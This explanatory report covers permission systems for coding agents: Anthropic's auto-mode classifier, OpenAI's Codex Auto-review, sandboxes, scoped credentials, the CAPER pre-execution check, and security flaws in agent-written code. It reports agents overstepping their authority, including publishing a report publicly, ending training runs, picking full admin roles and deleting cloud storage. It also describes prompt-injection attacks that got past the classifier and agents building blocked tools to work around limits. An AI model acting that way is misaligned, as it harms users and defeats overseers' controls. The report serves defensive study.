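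The setting may explain some of the approvals. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. Most practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they grant access more willingly in an isolated environment, so a developer with customer data at stake would probably refuse more often than these testers did. But people who know somebody is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

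Anthropic sells the classifier and used the study to justify replacing approval prompts with it. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to catch than actions that exceed an agent's authority but are meant to help the user. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to dismiss, at least for obvious dangers and people who approve prompts with little attention.

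### What auto mode checks

Auto mode is Anthropic's name for running Claude Code with the action classifier in place of routine prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. The current documentation from Anthropic gives a fixed order of checks, which in simplified form is:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules. A deny-rule blocks a matching command, an ask-rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow-rule normally lets the command run.
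2. Read-only actions and edits to the project's files go ahead, with exceptions for certain protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

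The classifier has to assess what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the script's contents, not just the command that runs it. A question from the user such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission to start.

Under the current rules, telling the agent "you can force-push" does not authorise a force push, because the user hasn't named the branch whose history on the server would be overwritten. An approval normally covers one action. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default policy would allow. That limit can be lost if the harness summarises a long conversation and drops the message, so Anthropic recommends a deny-rule for any limit that must hold.

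In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could argue persuasively that a deletion was safe. It also removes tool results because they can contain hostile text. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier does not receive the file, but it does receive the command that would send the passwords, and nothing in the user's messages supports that command.

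This design withholds information that the classifier sometimes needs. In a case like the "cancel my job" incident, the classifier can't distinguish a job name the model found in a search from one it made up. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard uncommitted work.

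A scanner separate from the classifier examines the text the agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like a prompt injection. When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, the classifier reviews the assignment and later the finished work.

Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public site.
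- In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips.
- When a user asked for read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

None of the three involved an attacker, and in each case the agent then found a safer route or asked the user.

### How Codex's automatic review differs

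OpenAI released a comparable feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. These are mainly requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as making a blocked network connection or editing a file outside the permitted folders. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review.

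Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. Besides the user's messages, it gets the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, and it can look up missing facts but can't change anything. This makes it easier for the reviewer to establish where a job's name came from, but it also means that text planted in a file can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. It is unclear from published results which design is safer, because the two companies tested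 on different material.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run remote code or send data out. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the tests include destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those actions because they weren't serious enough to block.

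OpenAI measured how often the reviewer refused requests needlessly, using requests that people inside the company had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. But people who approve almost everything will sometimes approve a dangerous request, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct, and some of its approvals may have repeated a person's mistake.

Codex stops the task after repeated refusals. A user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. OpenAI's own testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the company said in April that it was working on fixes. It also warns that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions.

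### What the error rates mean

In March, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reviews whatever the filter blocked, writing out its reasoning before it decides.

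| | Real actions blocked needlessly | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous in the same way as the 52. With both stages, the classifier stops about 8 of the 10. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, so about one in six blocked actions is dangerous. The fast filter alone would stop about 9 of the 10 but would also block about 850 harmless actions. Adding the slower stage lets through about one more dangerous action but avoids blocking about 810 harmless ones.

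If people caught the same share as the testers, they would stop one or two of the 10, while nobody would stop any in bypass mode. Anthropic similarly considers auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

A human reviewer would soon stop trusting an alarm that was wrong five times out of six. In auto mode, most of these alarms go to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically leads to a single retry. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone would produce about the same figure if a typical session sent 25 actions to the classifier.

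The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, since Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or something had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to a force push, but the classifier could count the request as approval. As of March, Anthropic had found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. The current requirement that users name the specific danger seems to address the same weakness.

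Later tests show some improvement against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones that had succeeded. Apollo then tested the strengthened version on a second set of attacks, which Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

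Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure slightly overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had worked on the first set. If the old version also missed 12% of the second set, the new one would have missed about 8% of it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

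### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

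Serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The sessions were real, unlike those in the tester experiment, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions ran in each mode or how many its system flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions ran longer. The published shares would then mean 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would have caused more harm despite its lower percentage. If the system had instead flagged fewer sessions in auto mode than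 under manual approval, the percentages would understate auto mode's advantage.

Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. People may have kept the prompts because they worked on riskier systems, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the prompts helped. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer, but testing the claim would require comparing harm per completed task between modes among users doing similar work.

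### The new default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had chosen a different default kept it, although some would see a one-time offer to switch. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves. By November, recent versions started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

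Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides safety. It reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, developers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, though busier developers may have been more eager to adopt it. Auto mode also lets newer models work unattended for hours. When it announced the change, Anthropic stopped charging customers on the four plans for the extra model use that the classifier requires.

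The new default changes how the agent behaves as well as how its actions are checked. According to Anthropic, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill explicitly relies on them. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, the product that stopped to ask had by far the lowest rate of overeager actions. The agent may therefore propose more actions based on bad guesses than it did when a person reviewed them. Anthropic's error rates wouldn't show this increase, because they apply to actions the agent has already proposed.

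Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when the changes involve important production systems. A team can arrange this with an ask-rule. A person who sees three such prompts a day should be less tired than one who sees 100. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fewer prompts may not be enough. Users are more willing to reject plans, which suggests that describing in ordinary English what a command will change could also help.

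Willison had objected to the approach from the start. He wrote on his blog, as quoted by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". Unlike a fixed rule, a model may block an action once and allow the same action another time.

When the default changed, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the planted commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package that looked like a normal part of a project's setup. He had predicted a disaster in coding agent security for 2026 and wrote that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong".

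### Independent tests and Anthropic's reply

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the request unclear. They don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figure of 17%, because the workloads were fundamentally different. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed in their test, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's. Neither miss rate applies to every team, but one whose members often write requests such as "remove the old ones" should expect more misses than Anthropic's figure suggests. The test also dates from shortly after the March launch, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules.

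Rehberger's August 2026 attack, which misled Claude Code about its surroundings, succeeded with auto mode on. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026), one version of the attack worked in four of five runs and two others in three of five, so the reported success rate of up to 80% rests on very few runs. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, pointed out that in a few runs of the same experiment, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode wrongly blocked the command.

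*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. The company regarded auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and operating-system isolation combined with network access control as the real security boundary.

Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's publicity for the Trajectory Labs test, in which no attack on auto mode succeeded. The two results are compatible, because the test's 72 scenarios didn't include Rehberger's attack. But in the August announcement, Anthropic gave the test result its own section and said only near the end that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". A reader could easily have concluded that the classifier was a security boundary.

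On 1 September Anthropic released a version in which auto mode approves fewer actions by itself. For example, it no longer approves requests for the credentials that cloud providers issue to their machines, unless the user's settings mark such requests as expected. It also asks the user before the agent first reads a file outside the project. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

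Willison agreed with Rehberger that if an agent might attract a determined attacker, the only safe way to run it is in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials it can reach.

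## Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox limits what a command can do, so it still helps after hostile text has misled the agent or the agent has guessed wrong. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't have to predict what the command will do before it runs. Its protection depends on what is inside it. An agent that can reach only one folder can still do serious harm if that folder contains the password to a production database.

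### File isolation

With file isolation, the operating system checks each attempt by a command to open, change or delete a file against a list of permitted folders. The same checks apply to any program the command starts and, unlike an allow-rule, don't depend on how the command is worded.

Limiting where an agent can write files protects the rest of the laptop but not the project. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that an agent in a Docker sandbox works by default on the developer's real project folder, so its changes appear on their machine immediately. Version control can restore committed files but not uncommitted work.

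Many sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including the cloud keys in the home folder. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name each one.

Files that an agent writes inside a sandbox may later run outside it. Zed, which makes a code editor with its own agent sandbox, warns that this can happen when a developer next builds the project in an ordinary terminal. Vendors protect some of these files. Codex makes the project's Git data read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings and to the scripts that Git runs automatically. Vendors can't protect every such file, because the agent's job includes writing code and build files.

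File isolation breaks tools that store data elsewhere on the machine, such as some package managers, until the user grants access to those folders. Docker does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a project whose tests run in Docker needs an exception.

### Network limits

A sandboxed command usually cannot connect directly to the internet. It has to go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested site against a list of permitted ones. This can remove one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, a way to send data out.

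File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Data can still leak through permitted sites. GitHub hosts code that agents need, but anyone can publish there, and Anthropic warns that allowing all of github.com can enable data theft. By default, Anthropic's proxy checks only the site's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from a leak. A permitted package registry can also supply a malicious package, although the package's code then runs inside the sandbox.

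Network limits can also break the tests that the developer wants fixed. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted site, because they ignore the proxy. A test that reads from a database would fail for a reason unrelated to the bug. Anthropic suggests running the script outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access. Anthropic also advises reviewing the script before each run, because the agent can edit any script in the project folder.

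### Short-lived credentials

An agent that has fixed the tests may still need a credential to push the fix. OWASP recommends giving agents temporary credentials limited to the current task instead of the developer's long-lived ones.

Time limits mainly help against theft. Cline's npm token still worked eight days after the maintainers thought they had removed it, and a token that expired within an hour would probably have been useless by then. Limits on scope also help against accidents. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an expiry time wouldn't have prevented it, but a token without permission to delete storage would have.

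Another approach is to let the agent use a credential it cannot read. When the sandbox in Copilot's command-line tool is on, commands receive placeholders instead of the developer's Git and GitHub tokens. A proxy swaps in the real token only on requests to approved addresses. A hijacked agent therefore cannot leak the real token, but it can still do whatever the token permits at those addresses.

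GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* notes that placeholders don't hide secrets in credential files, and that a command approved to run outside the sandbox can receive the real values. Some tools also stop working, including those that sign requests with the secret, because the proxy would have to recalculate the signature. Claude Code offers placeholders too, but users have to set them up for each credential.

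### Separate accounts

A separate account gives the agent its own access rights instead of the developer's. On a laptop, this can be a restricted user account or a virtual machine that contains only the project. On a service such as GitHub, it is an identity with its own permissions.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on a remote machine, has such an identity. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/". The build pipeline doesn't run on its changes until somebody with write access approves, and the person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request. An agent with these rights could not have deleted colleagues' branches from the server, however it interpreted "clean up old branches".

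The agent can still put flawed or hostile code on its own branch, and a reviewer may merge it. Somebody also has to create the account and keep its permissions up to date. The agent also loses access to whatever the developer set up locally, such as a test database.

The table applies the four measures to the request to fix the failing tests, adding one at a time. In this example, the file limits restrict only writing, and the network list allows the code host and the package registry.

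| Limits in place | What the agent can still reach |
|---|---|
| None | The project, the home folder, environment variables, cloud keys, the package registry, the shared repository and any website |
| Limits on writing files | All of these, but on the laptop it can change only project and temporary files. It can still delete cloud servers with the developer's keys |
| Network limits added | The cloud keys, but not the cloud provider. It can still push to the shared repository, publish a package, or post a stolen key on the code host |
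| Stored credentials hidden and replaced with a one-hour token for this repository | The project, package downloads and, for an hour, any branch of this repository |
| A separate account that can push only to its own branch | A copy of the project, package downloads and that branch |

### What the products do by default

Vendors changed these settings several times in 2026. GitHub (2026) released sandboxes for Copilot in public preview on 2 June. Cursor's current recommended default, which sandboxes shell commands when possible, dates from 29 May, according to its *Run Modes* page.

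| Product and date or version of its documentation | Sandbox at first start | Default file limits in the sandbox | Default network access in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, version 2.1.285 | Off | Writes in the project and a temporary folder; reads almost anywhere | Closed until the user or the action classifier permits a site, but open in bypass mode |
| Codex on a laptop, June 2026 | On | Writes in the project and temporary folders | Closed |
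| Copilot command-line tool, September 2026 or later | Off | Writes in the project, temporary folders and some caches; reads selected other folders | Open to the internet |
| Cursor, October 2026 | On for shell commands that can work within its limits | Writes in the project and temporary folders; reads almost anywhere | Open to Cursor's list of package and developer sites |

Codex is the only one of the four that restricts writing and blocks network access by default. Barbaste and colleagues also found that Codex had the most extensive safety controls of the eleven harnesses they studied. Anthropic regards this kind of isolation as Claude Code's real security boundary, but it is off by default for new users, who start with the classifier on.

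Copilot's sandbox blocks most of the home folder, but GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that, by default, commands can read package managers' stored tokens so that installations work. With the internet also open, a hijacked agent could steal these tokens and send them out. Cursor's list of permitted sites includes github.com, which Anthropic warns about. Since 1 October Cursor users have been able to require approval for reads outside the project, but this isn't the default.

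If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, while the Copilot app refuses to run them. Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor all let the agent retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, usually after a person or a classifier approves. In Claude Code, a matching allow-rule also counts as approval, so a broad rule saved months earlier can remove much of the sandbox's protection unless the user turns retries off.

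Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default and allows access to common package sites. According to GitHub, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not tool servers, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

### How OpenAI restricts Codex internally

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published on 8 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) describes how it configures Codex for its own staff. The published settings do the following:

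- They permit only the read-only and project-writing sandbox modes. Administrators enforce this, so an employee can't choose full access.
- They permit expected websites, block at least one public text-sharing site, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages.
- They keep the logins for Codex and its tool servers in the operating system's protected credential store.
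- They let some routine commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval.
- They record prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections.

When a security tool on an employee's computer reports something unusual, an AI agent reads these records and passes its analysis to the security team. The records include the user's original request, which helps the team distinguish an attack from a harmless mistake.

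The settings are stricter than Codex's defaults in that employees can't turn the sandbox off, but looser in that employees can reach some websites without asking. OpenAI doesn't report how many incidents the settings prevented or how much work they interrupted. The article also doesn't describe temporary credentials for developers' cloud accounts, so it is unclear how OpenAI limits those.

### Running a command in a copy first

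A sandbox doesn't stop the agent from destroying the project it is working on. The command "make clean" normally deletes files that a build can recreate, but each project defines the command for itself, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell what it will delete. In an example from Wu and colleagues, it deletes only the build folder in one project, but the source code and version history in another.

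CAPER, which Wu and colleagues described in October 2026, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated environment that contains the project.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read and which sites it tried to contact, and condenses this into a short report.
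4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked for a routine database update, but the update command also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, so CAPER restored it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the update.

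CAPER had a 6.7% harm rate on SABER, compared with at least 14.8% for the six alternatives and 19.7% with no approval. Claude Code's auto mode had the 14.8% rate, although it used an OpenAI model as the classifier. In a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced that classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code and kept the same models, and the harm rate fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

The advantage was much larger on tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with CAPER and in at least 35.3% with the alternatives. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. CAPER wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, while CAPER's reviewing model blocked 61.8% when it had to decide without the report. Wu and colleagues built this benchmark themselves to test for the kind of harm CAPER is designed to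 detect.

CAPER can undo only what happens inside the copy. Restoring the snapshot doesn't retrieve a password that a command sent to a stranger or a database it deleted at a hosting company. CAPER therefore keeps the network off and reports attempted connections without completing them. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took place on the hosting company's servers, but it would also stop any legitimate command that needs a remote service. A program may also behave differently in the copy than it does later, and none of the tests included an attacker who tried to exploit that.

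The delay is modest, with the reviewing model typically taking 3.2 seconds per command and the sandbox adding about half a second to each command it allowed. The agent safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, down from 57.4% without an approval step, partly because it more often declined a task or stopped to ask.

### What restrictions cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work agents still complete under tighter limits. It did not test whether the limits stop attacks. The study, published in August and funded by the researchers' company, Accomplish AI, ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three levels of restriction.

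At the loosest level, the agent had full administrative control and unrestricted network access. At the middle level, it ran under a separate, ordinary user account. The strictest level also limited network access to 205 developer sites and the harness maker's own service, and made most of the file system read-only.

All 12 combinations did worse under the strictest level. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code had the largest drop in success rate, 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. The success rate of Grok 4.5 in its maker's own harness fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%.

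Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest level. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agent lost administrative control, and then to 65.1% under the strictest level. Most of the drop came from losing administrative control. A coding agent on a laptop usually runs under an ordinary account already, so the further drop of 1.8 points is probably a better guide to how much a sandbox would lower success there, at least on tasks that remain possible.

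Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. Most of the additional failures were timeouts, and most of the rest were wrong solutions. In two tasks examined more closely, nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from source. The agents had not been told about the restrictions. Telling them at the start might have saved some of this effort, but the study didn't test that.

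A team can estimate how much planned limits will reduce agents' success by first running known solutions under those limits. Agents' success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different one.

The study leaves out the time people spend on setup. Claude Code's sandbox needs extra software on Linux, doesn't run directly on Windows, and needs an exception for each incompatible tool. A developer with a deadline may find it quicker to switch the sandbox off.

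The lack of a sandbox similarly tempts users to give an agent full access. Wiesen, an engineer on OpenAI's Codex team, recalls that in September 2025 Codex had no sandbox for Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. A sandbox that allows most ordinary work therefore makes full access less tempting, but one that often blocks that work makes it more tempting.

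### Official advice and who has to follow it

OWASP recommends that developers run agents in a container, virtual machine or temporary cloud workspace, block access to stored keys, and turn off the network when a task doesn't need it. Codex's default comes closest to this. On a laptop, Claude Code and Copilot start with the developer's full credentials and no sandbox, which OWASP specifically warns against.

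David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice in more general terms.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for information systems in general, whose current revision dates from 2020. Davidovich and colleagues based their limits on the catalogue's controls for network boundaries, file access, process isolation and least privilege, but they don't claim that their setup complies with it. The controls don't settle practical questions about coding agents, such as whether an agent may retry a blocked command outside its sandbox.

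OWASP's cheat sheet and David C's article are non-binding advice. Whether an organisation must apply NIST's controls depends on the laws and contracts that cover it.

An employer's rules are more likely to bind an individual developer. All four vendors let administrators enforce at least some sandbox settings. In Claude Code, for example, administrators can require the sandbox, prevent the program from starting without it and forbid retries outside it. Developers who work without an administrator, as many open-source maintainers do, get the vendor's defaults unless they change the settings.

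## Security flaws in the code agents write

An agent can stay inside its sandbox, do only what the user authorised, and still write a program that attackers can break into. The flaws then harm the program's users after release. Permission prompts and classifiers do little to prevent this, because the user asked the agent to write the code.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a page to a web shop where customers can view an invoice. The agent writes this:

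```python
@app.get("/invoices/<number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return find_invoice(number)
```

Suppose an agent writes code that checks that a visitor has logged in, looks up the invoice whose number is in the web address, and returns it. The agent also writes a test in which a customer named Ana logs in and opens her own invoice, number 1042. The test passes because the right invoice appears. But the code never compares the invoice's owner with the visitor, so any other customer who logs in and requests invoice 1042 can read it too. A test would expose the flaw if it logged in as another customer, requested the same invoice, and checked that the request was refused.

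Static analysis, which automatically inspects source code for known kinds of flaw without running it, can easily miss this flaw. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) notes that it misses insecure code that matches none of its rules. Here the flaw is a missing check, and the policy on who may see which invoice is specific to the shop.

### Flaws in real projects

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had opted in by installing an open-source tool from Entire.io, which logs each session and records line by line whether the agent or a person wrote the committed code. The researchers sorted the sessions into three groups:

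- Human-only (25.0% of sessions): people wrote all the committed code, though the agent may have explained code or helped to find a bug.
- Collaborative (33.9%): both wrote some of it.
- Vibe coding (41.1%): the agent wrote more than 99% of it.

Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the months before September.

The researchers counted flaws by running Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project before and after every commit. They counted a warning that appeared only after the commit as a new flaw, and one that disappeared as a fix.

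| Kind of commit | New flaws per 1,000 added lines | Fixed flaws per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Collaborative | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe-coded | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| All | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many flaws per line as human-only commits and 3.2 times as many as collaborative ones. Net of fixes, collaborative and human-only commits added flaws at about the same rate (0.07 and 0.08), compared with 0.39 for vibe-coded commits. The excess therefore appears in commits where people wrote almost nothing, not in all commits involving an agent.

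These figures don't show that an agent would write 3.8 times as many flaws as a person doing the same job. The developers were early adopters of a new tool who were willing to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own repository. The sample includes no private company code.

People also choose when to vibe code. They may do it mostly for new web applications, which handle untrusted input and where a scanner would flag more problems than in a documentation change. Less experienced developers may vibe code more often, and the code they write by hand might also have more flaws than average.

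An overall rate of 0.13 is possible only if vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of the added lines, so the other commits must have been much larger. Very large commits often contain generated files or copied libraries. If a scanner finds little in those, they lower the human-only rate even though the handwritten code is no safer.

Scanner errors may not be equally common in all three groups, so they may not cancel out in the comparison. A single rule produced 33% of the new warnings. It flags build pipelines that refer to an outside component by a movable label. This is a real weakness of the kind that pins are meant to prevent, but not a flaw in the product itself. If agents set up pipelines more often in vibe-coded projects, this rule alone could explain part of the gap. But the scanner would probably miss flaws like the one on the invoice page, whoever wrote the code.

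### Veracode's tests

Tests with fixed tasks remove the differences between people and projects. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 programming tasks in July. Veracode reports an average security pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in its first report a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 68%.

Veracode sells code scanning and repair, and its announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends its own products alongside the results. The tasks gave no security guidance, and Veracode tested models on their own, not agents that could run and revise their code. Veracode describes the 56% as an average over more than 100 models tracked since the programme began. Because that average includes old models, it moves slowly and could hide recent progress.

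Pass rates also varied widely by type of flaw. Models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptography and 83% of those on SQL injection. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in another visitor's browser, and 12% on log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's activity records. The same models would have had a higher average if more of the tasks had been on SQL injection.

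In late October Veracode (2026) reported a new average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the results with July's for each kind of flaw. Scores for cryptography and SQL injection had barely changed, and the score for cross-site scripting had risen from 15% to 18%, so most of the gain came from log injection, the only other kind tested.

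The new record of 73% is also a smaller advance than Veracode suggests. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini the autumn before (Veracode, 2025). On 80 tasks, one percentage point is about one task.

### A harder test for agents

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested complete agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers, several of whom work for Alibaba, removed the code that had contained each vulnerability, along with anything from the rest of its function to much of the project, and asked an agent to write it again. The specification described only what the code should do. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against the running program.

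Code that does nothing can pass security tests, so a task counted as solved only if the code passed both functional and security tests. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the code worked, depending on the agent. But the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks, and the other five did so on 16.4% to 24.7%.

The agents did best on memory safety, which depends on local checks such as whether an item fits in the space reserved for it. On average, they solved 34.3% of those tasks, 18.3% of the access-control tasks (the family that includes the invoice flaw), and 0.7% of the tasks on withholding sensitive information. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the specification leaves out. A careful programmer includes a size check without being asked, but the code alone doesn't show which data the owner wants to keep private.

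Agents' own tests didn't reliably prevent security flaws. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a problem with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read the files with a library's default settings, which process file contents with too few safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's safe option and passed.

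The 25.1% doesn't estimate how much ordinary agent-written code is secure, because the researchers favoured vulnerabilities with large, complicated fixes and took every task from a place where real software had already had a vulnerability. The original code would score zero on the same test, so the benchmark can't show whether agents write more or less secure code than people do.

Results are very different on other tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 produced working, secure code in 86.7% of runs on 48 tasks. Such benchmarks are more useful for comparing models and finding their weaknesses than for predicting how many flaws a team will ship.

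### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents usually add to an existing project, and they imitate its code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when that code is flawed. They prepared 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other.

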